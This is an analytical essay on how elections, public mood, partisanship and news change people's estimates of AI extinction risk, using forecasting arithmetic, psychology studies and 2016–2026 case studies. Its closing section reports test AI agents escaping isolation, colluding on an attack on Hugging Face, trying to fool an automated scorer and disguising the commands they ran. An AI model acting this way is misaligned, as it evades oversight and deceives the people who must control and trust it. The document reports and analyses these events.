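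| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If someone accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and assumes progress will be either slow or rapid, subsidies that raise their probability of rapid progress from 30% to 50% should raise their risk estimate from 4.4% to 6%. Their estimate can't go above 10% unless they reject those figures.

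Forecasters should be more careful in the opposite case, when a treaty slows AI down. Progress might be slow because governments restrained it or because the technology turned out to be harder than expected, and the 2% estimate averages over both. A world that could build dangerous AI but has agreed not to may be less safe than one that doesn't know how, because countries can break an agreement.

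The panel's figures already include some response from society. In their written reasons, both worried and unworried experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into passing protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. To use the governance formula, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with and without such laws. They have already estimated another input, the chance that a major government restricts an AI release, which the median expert puts at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

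Asking separate questions also helps people keep other political fears out of their P(doom). Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one from AI. An election that makes nuclear war more likely should raise the 15% but may not affect the 10%. Under the same assumption, the experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Even if someone has excellent reasons to dread that, it shouldn't count towards P(doom) unless the change is permanent and drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

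### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect politics. If a published P(doom) frightens a government into acting, the risk may fall below the published figure. Philosophers call such a forecast *self-defeating*. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a standard example from the 1960s in which an agricultural economist predicts a low price for wheat. Farmers may then plant less of it, and the price will be higher than predicted.

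Suppose again that the risk is 5% with effective governance and 15% without it, and that each percentage point in a respected institute's published forecast adds five percentage points to the chance of effective governance.

| Published forecast | Chance of effective governance | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 15% | 75% | 7.5% |

The institute would be right if it published 10%, but wrong if it published 5% or 15%. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that such a stable forecast always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the published number.

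A parliament's response to a forecast isn't always smooth. Suppose parliament is certain to pass an effective law if the institute forecasts a risk of 10% or more, and certain not to otherwise. The risk is then 5% after a forecast of at least 10% and 15% after a lower one, so no number the institute publishes can be correct. In practice nobody knows exactly what would persuade a parliament, and this uncertainty makes the expected response smoother.

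The Covid-19 pandemic provides a real case. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published a report predicting that the virus would overwhelm Britain's health service within weeks unless the government took drastic action. As the philosopher Lucie White recounts, the government abandoned its strategy within days and imposed many restrictions. *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that the team's model may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. We therefore can't judge the model's prediction for an unrestricted epidemic simply by comparing it with the epidemic that followed.

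Successful warnings can look foolish afterwards for the same reason. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that never came. It never came partly because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. If governments regulate AI strictly and nothing terrible happens, some people will say that the regulation worked and others that there was never any danger, and the outcome alone won't show who is right.

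*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes conditional forecasts as a remedy. An institute that puts the risk at 15% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act can alarm a government without making either figure false. The essay also mentions *sleepwalk bias*, Stefan Schubert's name for a tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. If forecasters have this bias, their overall estimates are too high even if their conditional ones are right. But people have also ignored warnings, such as those about overfishing, and nobody can say how common the bias is without a representative sample of past warnings.

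Forecasters who want governments to act have a reason to blur the distinction. The essay suggests that climate scientists face this problem, because a prediction that allows for future cuts in emissions might weaken the alarm that leads to those cuts. An AI researcher who accepts both the 15% and the 5%, and thinks action is likely, could give an overall estimate of 7%. But they may quote only the 15%, worried that a minister who hears 7% will decide the problem is being dealt with. A minister who treats the 15% as the overall risk, then raises it because the government isn't acting, will count that inaction twice.

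## What experiments show about mood, party and judged risk

Someone's P(doom) can rise after an election because they now think effective regulation is less likely, which may be reasonable. It can also rise because the result frightened them, or because they want to show what they think of the winner. Psychologists and economists have studied these last two effects for decades, but nearly always with questions about illness, terrorism or the economy. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes people's mood and then asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

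### Bad news and unrelated risks

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how common various dangers were. Readers of the sad report gave higher estimates for many risks, including ones unrelated to the story. A report of a happy event lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

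Johnson and Tversky expected the effect to be strongest for risks that resembled the one in the story, but it wasn't. If an account of a fatal fire raised only people's estimates of deaths in fires, the reason might be that they had fires on their minds or had concluded that fires were more common than they had thought. But mood is a much better explanation if their estimates for floods and cancer go up as well.

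We could use the same idea to check a person's P(doom). An election result is not evidence about asteroids, so if their estimates of the risk from AI and from an asteroid impact both rise the morning after a vote, their mood has probably affected both.

Strong emotion may also lead people who are asked how likely an outcome is to answer how bad it would be. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that emotional people tend to focus on an outcome's severity and pay little attention to its probability. Few outcomes are worse than extinction, so an estimate of 30% may partly reflect how much the idea horrifies the person giving it.

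### Fear and anger after September 2001

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can have opposite effects on judged risk. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people made optimistic estimates and accepted gambles. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that fear makes people feel uncertain and powerless, while anger makes them feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it.

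Most of the participants were students, and three of the four studies measured their usual temperament. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner's team could test the idea while the whole country was thinking about a real danger. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports the results for 973 Americans aged 13 to 88.

*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a November 2001 survey that participants answered at home through internet-connected televisions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write about what made them most angry, afraid or sad about the September 11 attacks. Each person then saw a picture and heard a clip that matched the emotion. The angry group's clip was about people celebrating the attacks, the fearful group's was a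 warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sad group's was about a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of each of eight events in the next 12 months.

Fear raised people's estimates and anger lowered them. The same pattern held for emotions people already felt. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

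The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about mood. First, the fearful group heard a warning about a specific danger, so its content, rather than their fear, may have raised their estimates. Second, four of the five questions about terrorism asked people to predict their own reactions: whether they would sleep badly, travel less, check their post for suspicious items or take antibiotics for anthrax. A frightened person who expects to sleep badly may be predicting accurately.

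Mood also accounted for only a small part of the error in people's estimates. People gave themselves about a 20% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which in a country of roughly 285 million would mean 57 million casualties. Angry participants greatly overestimated the danger too. Anger made their estimates more accurate only because it lowered estimates that were far too high.

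Some of the differences between people may have been reasonable. Fischhoff and colleagues found that those living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher probabilities for the terrorism questions, but not for catching flu, suffering a violent crime or dying from any cause. General pessimism should have raised their flu estimates too. People near the site may have reasoned that terrorists would return to the same targets. But the effect was weak, with a correlation of −0.10 between distance and judged terrorism risk.

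People may not notice when their estimates change. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports a follow-up study that ran until late 2002. People's judgments had shifted in line with their personal experiences, but they did not recognise the shift. Writing down a P(doom) before an election would therefore help someone tell whether the vote had moved it.

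### Anger and bad events

Lerner told an interviewer, in an article carried by Cleveland Scene, that laboratories around the world had replicated the finding about fear and anger. But when Lu, Efendic and Feldman planned the study they report in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), they knew of no published direct replication of the 2001 paper. Both statements could be true, since many laboratories test an old idea with a new method instead of repeating the original study.

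Lu and colleagues repeated the three studies of temperament with 780 Americans online. Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them, compared with other people of their age and sex, on a scale from −4 to 4. Some events were good, such as marrying someone wealthy, and others were bad, such as having a heart attack. The table shows how much more optimistic people were for each additional point on an emotion scale, with the other two emotions held constant. Negative numbers mean more pessimism.

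| | Good events | Bad events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Anger | +0.68 | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| Happiness | +0.41 | +0.28 | +0.34 |

(The emotion scales have different lengths, so the sizes in different rows are not comparable.)

Fearful people were more pessimistic about everything. Angry people were more optimistic about good events but more pessimistic about bad ones, so the overall figure of +0.22 for anger combines two opposite results. That figure also depends on adjusting for people's levels of fear and happiness. Without that adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15. Chambers (2024) recommended the replication for publication in an editorial titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

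It is unclear whether anger would lower a P(doom), even though Lerner and Keltner thought that emotions matter most for ambiguous events, and the future of AI is very ambiguous. Lu and colleagues found that angry people were more optimistic about ambiguous events, which they identified by how certain and controllable participants thought the events were. But six of the seven ambiguous events were good, such as winning an award or getting a better job, so anger may have gone with optimism because the events were good rather than because they were ambiguous.

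Extinction is about as bad as an event can be, so the replication suggests that fearful people and angry people would both give a higher P(doom), but it is far from a test of that. Lu and colleagues left out the one study in which Lerner and Keltner had induced emotions, so their results describe people who tend to be angry and don't show the effect of making someone angry. They also asked participants to compare their own chances with other people's, which makes no sense for a disaster that would kill everyone.

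### When the White House changes hands

Economists have much better data on party than psychologists have on mood, because surveys have asked Americans about the economy for decades and the presidency regularly switches between parties. Econlife's *Post Election Consumer Spending* (2024) reports that Republicans scored 40 points higher than Democrats in the University of Michigan's survey of consumers during Donald Trump's first term. After Joe Biden became president, the gap reversed, and Democrats scored 40 points higher.

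Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found large shifts of this kind after the 2008 and 2016 elections. They also looked at records of household spending and found that the shifts had no effect on it.

A change in expectations could be rational even if it follows party lines. Financial Advisor's *Recovery Runs Into New Risk In Vast Partisan Gap On U.S. Economy* points out that a government's policies can hurt the other party's voters. For example, a tax reform that took effect in 2018 capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000, which cost people most in Democratic states with high taxes and expensive houses.

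That would explain why Democrats might expect their own finances to get worse under a Republican president, but the big changes are in expectations for the national economy. In surveys around 12 presidential elections since 1980, people sharply reversed those expectations when the other party took over, but did not reverse their expectations for their own finances and jobs. Both parties also share one national economy. Suppose that after an election Republicans raise their growth forecast from 1% to 3%, while Democrats cut theirs from 3% to 1%. Whatever growth turns out to be, the two groups' errors must add up to at least two percentage points.

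P(doom) is more like a forecast for the national economy than one for a household budget. People see their own wages and bills every month, which probably keeps their expectations about them realistic whoever is president. Nobody has similar experience of extinction to correct their estimates. If AI follows the same pattern as the economy, we should expect P(doom) to swing when a different party takes power.

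Economists disagree about whether people act on these swings. Kamdar and Ray (2023), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, argue that party affects what households buy as well as what they expect. In their data, a single measure of optimism describes most of a household's economic beliefs, so someone who is optimistic about one part of the economy tends to be optimistic about the rest. Households usually keep the same outlook, but when the presidency passes to the other party, optimists become pessimists and vice versa. Econlife also reports research at the University of Florida that links people's spending to how they feel about the economy.

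Even if Mian and colleagues are right that spending stays the same, that doesn't show people were insincere. A Democrat might sincerely expect a recession but also expect to keep their own job, and so have no reason to spend less. Similarly, people who report a high P(doom) and keep saving for retirement aren't necessarily insincere.

### Answers that show loyalty

*Expressive responding* means using a survey answer to show support for a side instead of reporting a belief. For *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people two unlabelled photographs soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. One showed the crowd at his ceremony, and the other showed the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Asked which photograph contained more people, 15% of Trump voters chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's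 voters. It is hard to believe that so many Trump voters misjudged the pictures, so most of them had probably recognised the photographs and wanted to support their president.

Researchers can reduce expressive responding by paying people to be right. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers made one party look good or bad. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. Adding a smaller payment for answering "don't know" brought the total reduction to about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement came from people who knew the answer or were aware that they didn't.

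This method fails for P(doom) for the same reason that ordinary bets on extinction do. Pollsters could instead first ask people what they think of the government's handling of AI, so that those who wanted to complain would have done so before they gave a probability. If people asked this first gave much lower probabilities than people who weren't, some of the higher answers would have been protests. Some people may also use the number to send a message, as Lina Khan perhaps did when she gave 15% as an optimist's answer.

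### Concern about AI by party

Republicans and Democrats have differed much less over AI than over the economy. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's earlier polls, taken while Biden was president. The gap closed after a Republican returned to the White House, as we would expect if some people's concern depends on who is in charge. But this is only one change of president, and AI also changed a lot over the same years, so the timing is weak evidence.

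Republicans and Democrats did differ in how much they trusted the government to regulate AI. In another 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore agree about how dangerous unregulated AI would be and still have different P(doom)s, for the reasons set out in the governance test.

Concern about AI in daily life is also a poor stand-in for P(doom). Someone who tells a pollster that they are worried may be thinking of their job, of faked videos or of their children's homework. To find out whether party affects P(doom), pollsters would have to ask the same people for probabilities before and after an election, and nobody seems to have done this. They would need at least three questions:

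- How likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe?
- How likely is that if governments do nothing about AI?
- How likely is a large asteroid to hit the Earth this century?

If an election changed only people's answers to the first question, they would probably have changed their minds about what governments will do. If it changed all three answers, the cause would more likely be mood. A change in only the first two would be harder to interpret, because people might expect the new government to speed up the AI race, or they might be using any question about AI to criticise it.

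### Would experts react in the same way?

None of these studies tested AI researchers or superforecasters on AI risk. These groups know more about the subject than the public does, but emotion may still affect their estimates. The researchers behind the 2001 survey had wondered about this, as they explain in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). The students in their laboratory had no strong feelings about the risks they judged, whereas the Americans in the national survey had both strong feelings and plenty of information. Fear and anger still moved the survey respondents' estimates in opposite directions.

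Professional forecasters are better protected from the effects of mood and party on ordinary questions, because their forecasts are scored. If gloom makes a forecaster exaggerate the chance of a recession every time their party loses, their scores will suffer and they can learn to correct for it. A forecaster who has learned this might also correct for mood when judging AI risk, but they will never get a score for extinction, so they can't find out whether they have corrected too little or too much.

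Making people aware of the problem may help. A Stanford Center on Longevity summary of research on anger and risk notes that emotion influences people's risk judgments less when they pay attention to how they are making them. Superforecasters often write out their reasons, which could draw their attention to this process.

The surveys of AI researchers can't show whether their P(doom) depends on politics. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but Biden was president in both years. Many of the researchers also live outside the United States and may not care much which American party is in power.

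In a large and varied group, moods partly cancel out. Suppose an election adds three percentage points to the P(doom) of everyone it upsets and subtracts three from that of everyone it pleases. If the group is evenly split, its average stays the same. If 90 out of 100 members are upset, the average rises by 2.4 points. The average in a survey of experts who mostly share a political outlook could therefore shift after an election even if each person's reaction was small, and their agreement would make the change look better justified than it was.

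In a step-by-step model like Carlsmith's, by contrast, small reactions compound because the model multiplies its probabilities. If a bad week in politics led him to raise all six slightly, his overall estimate could more than double.

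## Cases in which politics or public mood moved estimates of AI risk

Few people have published an earlier P(doom), a later one and a political reason for the change. The known cases range from Donald Trump's first election in 2016 to the alarm of September 2026, and in several of them the person gave only one number, or none. We can still ask whether the news was relevant to the chance of effective governance, to how dangerous AI would be with or without that governance, or to neither.

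### The 2016 election

After Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, discussed what this meant for their work. In *What does Trump mean for EA*, one member wrote, without giving figures, that they now thought it more likely that AI would arrive within 20 years, that a military would build it, that countries would race for it, and that it would be unfriendly to humans.

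The list had eleven items, including the legal protection of poultry and income inequality in the United States. Nearly all moved in a direction most of the forum's readers would dislike, and the writer summed them up as "not great for most value systems". A bad mood can shift many estimates the same way at once, as it did for the newspaper readers in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. But one president can also make many separate things worse, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which happened.

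In the part of the discussion titled *Can I ask your rationale for P(AI created in next 20 years)*, the writer explained that higher US defence spending would put more resources into AI, and that other countries would hurry too if cooperation broke down. This mechanism is relevant because a race leaves less time to make systems safe. The objections were mostly about the size of the effect. One reader replied that the armed forces spent very little on AI, that companies and universities did most of the work, and that the new administration would probably hurt both. Another pointed out that Peter Thiel, an investor who had supported AI safety, was about to advise Trump on technology. A third doubted that faster was worse, since a later AI would immediately have more computers and data to exploit. The first reader was right to look to companies, which went on to build the most powerful systems.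 A race was a reasonable worry, but defence budgets were weak evidence for one.

One commenter thought that any large change of mind should have come before the vote. Another answered that this was true of beliefs about the voters but not of beliefs about the government. I think the second was right. Polls had already shown that nearly half of voters supported Trump, so his narrow win revealed little about the public, but it did settle who would run the country. Suppose someone had given him a 30% chance of winning, and put the risk from AI at 12% if he won and 10% if he lost. Their overall estimate should have been 10.6% before the vote and 12% after it. The same commenter worried that people would make major changes in a kneejerk reaction to a result they found horrible.

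Ten days after the election, Belfield (2016) argued in *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that Trump's character and policies would increase international tension, making arms races in new technologies more likely. He gave no number, but wrote that very bad outcomes, though still unlikely, had become significantly more plausible. Much of his essay concerns nuclear war and climate change, and he set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity. A reader who accepted all of it would therefore have had reason to raise their P(doom) by only part of the increase in overall danger. Belfield also considered and rejected the view that Trump, as a dealmaker with no interest in lecturing China or Russia, might lower tensions with both.

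### A summit, an executive order and a factor of two

In late 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* is a written exchange between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Nate Soares about how much hope to take from these events. They agreed on what the news was but changed their estimates by very different amounts.

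Habryka and Soares both compared events with what they had expected, which is the correct way to judge how much news should change an estimate. Habryka had not expected AI risk to become a major political topic, and was more hopeful than nine months earlier. Soares had expected governments to pay some attention, but less than they did. He thought the odds of success had improved by "a factor of two, from ~0% to ~0%", so he still considered success very unlikely.

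The joke is also sound arithmetic. The table shows what happens to three people's P(doom) when each doubles the odds of survival.

| P(doom) before | P(doom) after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |

They disagreed mostly about what regulation would achieve. Habryka thought rules and paperwork might delay dangerous AI by ten years, much as they have slowed other industries, and that somebody might use the time to find a solution he had missed. Soares had watched ten years of work on the problem and wasn't impressed. He also doubted that regulation would cause such a delay. He argued that regulators usually take decades to go from requiring forms to forbidding something, and that a new training method could make a limit on computing power useless. In terms of the governance test, Soares gave effective governance a low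 probability and also thought the governance on offer would leave the risk almost unchanged, and either belief would be enough to keep his estimate where it was.

Habryka also had a reason to be wary of attention from powerful people. He remembered how excited people had been in about 2015 when Elon Musk took an interest in AI risk, and thought it had turned out badly. His question about the summit was whether anyone was committing to anything real. By that standard, the developments of 2023 didn't last, because Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Anyone who had lowered their P(doom) because of the order should then have raised it again by roughly as much, unless they had already allowed for a repeal.

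### Marcus's 3%

In July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing large language models, raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. In May he had told Liron Shapira that AI might well cause a catastrophe but that extinction was very unlikely, because humans are resourceful and live all over the planet. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the probability at "maybe 3%". He gave no figure for his earlier view that extinction was "vanishingly unlikely".

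Marcus's reasons nearly all concerned Elon Musk. On 9 July Musk's company xAI presented its model Grok 4, and Musk said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Grok had been producing antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and xAI seemed to be fixing it by trial and error. The company had apparently skipped or botched safety checks that other developers treat as standard. Marcus added that Musk hoped to build billions of robots, that the US Defense Department had begun to use Grok, and that there was almost no regulation.

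The failures at xAI are evidence about whether companies will release systems they can't control, which is one of Carlsmith's six premises. The weak regulation is also relevant, but it wasn't new, since Biden's order had been revoked months before Marcus spoke to Shapira in May. The failure that summer of a plan to block state AI laws was a reason to lower the estimate, and Marcus himself wrote that Musk was losing political influence.

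How strong the new evidence would have to be depends on what "vanishingly unlikely" meant. If it meant 0.1%, a rise to 3% requires events about 31 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. If it meant 1%, the events need to be only about three times as likely. Grok's failures might be three times as likely in a world heading for extinction, but hardly 31 times, since a careless company can produce an offensive chatbot in either world.

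A better defence of the 3% is that it may include a risk Marcus had left out of his earlier estimate. In May he had mainly considered an AI that turned malicious by itself, or criminals with homemade weapons. In July he considered a powerful and reckless person who puts a badly controlled AI in charge of a vast number of machines. If so, he was right to add it. But he could have thought of it in May, so the change would be a correction that Musk prompted rather than a response to news. Marcus also refers in his closing sentence to "significant harm to the world", which is much milder than the extinction he had discussed with Shapira.

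### From 5% to 1% on "vibes"

In September 2025, by contrast, Nathan Young estimated in *My AI Vibes are Shifting* that his P(doom) had fallen from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He said the piece took him about 30 minutes to write, called the figures vibes, and told a critic that they were not predictions.

Young listed eleven considerations. He thought five lowered the risk, three raised it and three could go either way.

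| Direction | Considerations |
|---|---|
| Less risk | People have often wrongly expected the end of the world; expected dates for AGI were moving later; AI revenue was spread across many companies; that spread made huge spending on data centres harder to justify; the public was coming to dislike AI |
| More risk | Humanity may get only one try; the world is less stable than it was; the US might race if China pulled ahead |
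| Unclear | The time available to get AI right; the effects of training on human text; the cost of AI infrastructure |

Much of this list is political. Young thought that hostility to AI from artists, teachers and others would make regulation easier, and cited the blocked plan to restrict state AI laws. He also expected governments to find it easier to control many medium-sized companies than one giant.

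These are reasons to expect better governance, but they can't explain a fivefold fall by themselves. Suppose Young had reached 5% by assuming a 0.5% risk with effective governance, a 9.5% risk without it, and an even chance of each. To lower his estimate to 1%, he would have to become 94% sure of effective governance. Neither the failure of one bill nor the unpopularity of AI justifies that. Later expected dates for AGI could explain part of the fall, because they leave more time for regulation and research.

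A commenter who also considered politics reached the opposite conclusion. Their main objection was that the time left to align AI was shrinking. But they also thought Young had left out another top consideration, the rise of right-wing populism, particularly in the US, which seemed to reduce the chance of sensible governance "quite severely". Both were estimating the same term of the formula and could point to real events. Voters can turn against AI companies while electing a government that dislikes regulation. To settle which effect is larger, the two would have to choose a particular law or treaty and each estimate how likely it is to be adopted.

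The same commenter questioned whether many companies are easier to control than a few. Governments have to prevent every dangerous release if a single one could be a catastrophe. If each company has a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with three companies and about 40% with 25. So Young's evidence that the industry was spreading out might be a reason to raise his estimate.

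Other readers objected that Young had left out the most important question, how hard it is to control a system much smarter than people. He could reasonably leave it out of a list of *changes* if his view of it hadn't changed, but then both figures, the five and the one, depend mostly on something he didn't discuss.

### Washington changes its mind

The American government reversed its position on AI safety more than once in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By May 2026, the administration was discussing an executive order that might have the government review powerful models before release, much as Biden's officials had wanted. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

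In May, officials reacted to Anthropic's model Mythos, which was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that they considered it a threat to national security. Anthropic had already announced its own programme to limit the danger in April. A person who raised their P(doom) then, because AI had become good at hacking, should not have raised it again in May just because the government had noticed. The official reaction added some information, since officials may have seen tests that the public hadn't. Otherwise it was mainly a sign that governments might act, which was a reason to lower the estimate slightly.

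On 21 May Trump cancelled an order on AI safety a few hours before he was due to sign it. He did so after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks intervened, according to *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026) in the automatically compiled newsletter X-Risk Daily. If they were the reason, the cancellation shows how easily a few people could stop a policy, which is evidence about governance but not about how dangerous AI is, because nobody had discovered that Mythos was safe.

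The talks with China again suggested the opposite. In September the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, without giving details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump, whose dealmaking Belfield had doubted in 2016, was starting to make a deal, though not yet one that would stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

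Someone could have taken all of these events seriously without changing their P(doom) much. The table shows this for an imaginary person who puts the risk at 5% with effective governance and 15% without it, and who reacts quite strongly to each piece of news.

| After | Chance of effective governance | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | 50% | 10% |
| Its repeal, January 2025 | 30% | 12% |
| The plan to review models, early May 2026 | 45% | 10.5% |
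| The cancelled order, 21 May 2026 | 35% | 11.5% |
| The talks with China, November 2026 | 45% | 10.5% |

After nearly two years of reversals, this person's estimate is half a percentage point from where it began. If somebody with similar views had moved from 10% to 30% and back over the same period, these events would not explain the change.

No forecaster or market seems to have recorded a change in its estimate of extinction risk that we could trace to these decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts began only in September, so they include no figure from before the May reversals. At launch, the AI models' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. In October, Harford (2026) quoted a figure of less than 5% in *The problem with P(doom)*. If both figures measure the same thing, the estimate fell slightly in the weeks when public alarm was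 greatest, but two readings from a weekly series are too few to show a trend.

Prediction markets are little help in estimating this risk. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, anyone can bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2040. A trader with the username scrooge mcduck explains that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and people who bet against extinction can earn more elsewhere in the meantime. If such a price jumped after an election, the change would reflect the traders' mood as much as the risk.

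### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both statements.

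Some journalists soon combined the two statements. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) credits the figure to a "whistleblower" and moves the deadline to 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Other articles, such as Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, keep the two men's claims separate.

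| Source of the claim | Person credited | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | himself and colleagues | none given | end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | himself | more than 10% | within ten years |
| The Irish Times | a "whistleblower" at Anthropic | more than 10% | 2030 |
| Shendruk | Anthropic's head of alignment science | more than 10% | 2030, after quoting "the next decade" |

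The shorter deadline changes the claim a great deal. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%. Conversely, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% over ten years if it continued at the same rate. A reader of the wrong version would therefore think Hubinger more than twice as worried as he was. (The risk need not be even, and Hubinger's fear of AI that improves itself might put more of it early or late.)

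The number was not new. Wright (2026) notes in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given 10% to 25%. Hinton's 10–20% was two years old. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that in August, less than a month before the posts, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". None of the coverage gives an earlier figure for Hubinger, so we don't know whether his estimate had moved.

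The change was in the size of the audience. Within days, Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. Harford admits it isn't clear why this post drew such a strong reaction when earlier ones hadn't. He suggests the reason may have been the timing, so soon after an unsettling hack, or Hubinger's cheery exclamation mark.

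Millions of people apparently learned that week that leading AI researchers take extinction seriously, and it was reasonable for them to raise their P(doom) somewhat. Anyone who already knew Amodei's and Hinton's figures had much less to learn. The newly informed may also have taken the number differently from how Hubinger meant it. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for being very unsure about something unprecedented, while most people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

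People also disagreed about the speakers' motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be public relations, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes her, along with Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. We can't tell from the posts whether the published numbers are higher than what insiders believe, as Hall's suggestion implies, or lower, as Coxon's claim implies.

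### The evidence from July

The stronger reason to change an estimate in 2026 came two months earlier, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned about the break-in in stages. The table draws partly on the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

| 2026 | Event | What a reader could learn |
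|---|---|---|
| May–June | Agents get out of their test environments and onto the internet | Nothing yet |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face | At first only that an attack had happened |
| End of July | OpenAI gives a partial account | That its own models were responsible |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report | How many agents took part, and why |
| 8 September | Coxon and Hubinger post | What two insiders believe |
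| Following days | More than 110 million views | That the public is paying attention |

Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found ways to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They were trying to learn how an automated scorer would check their work so that they could fool it, even though they had already found a way to get the answers to their tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

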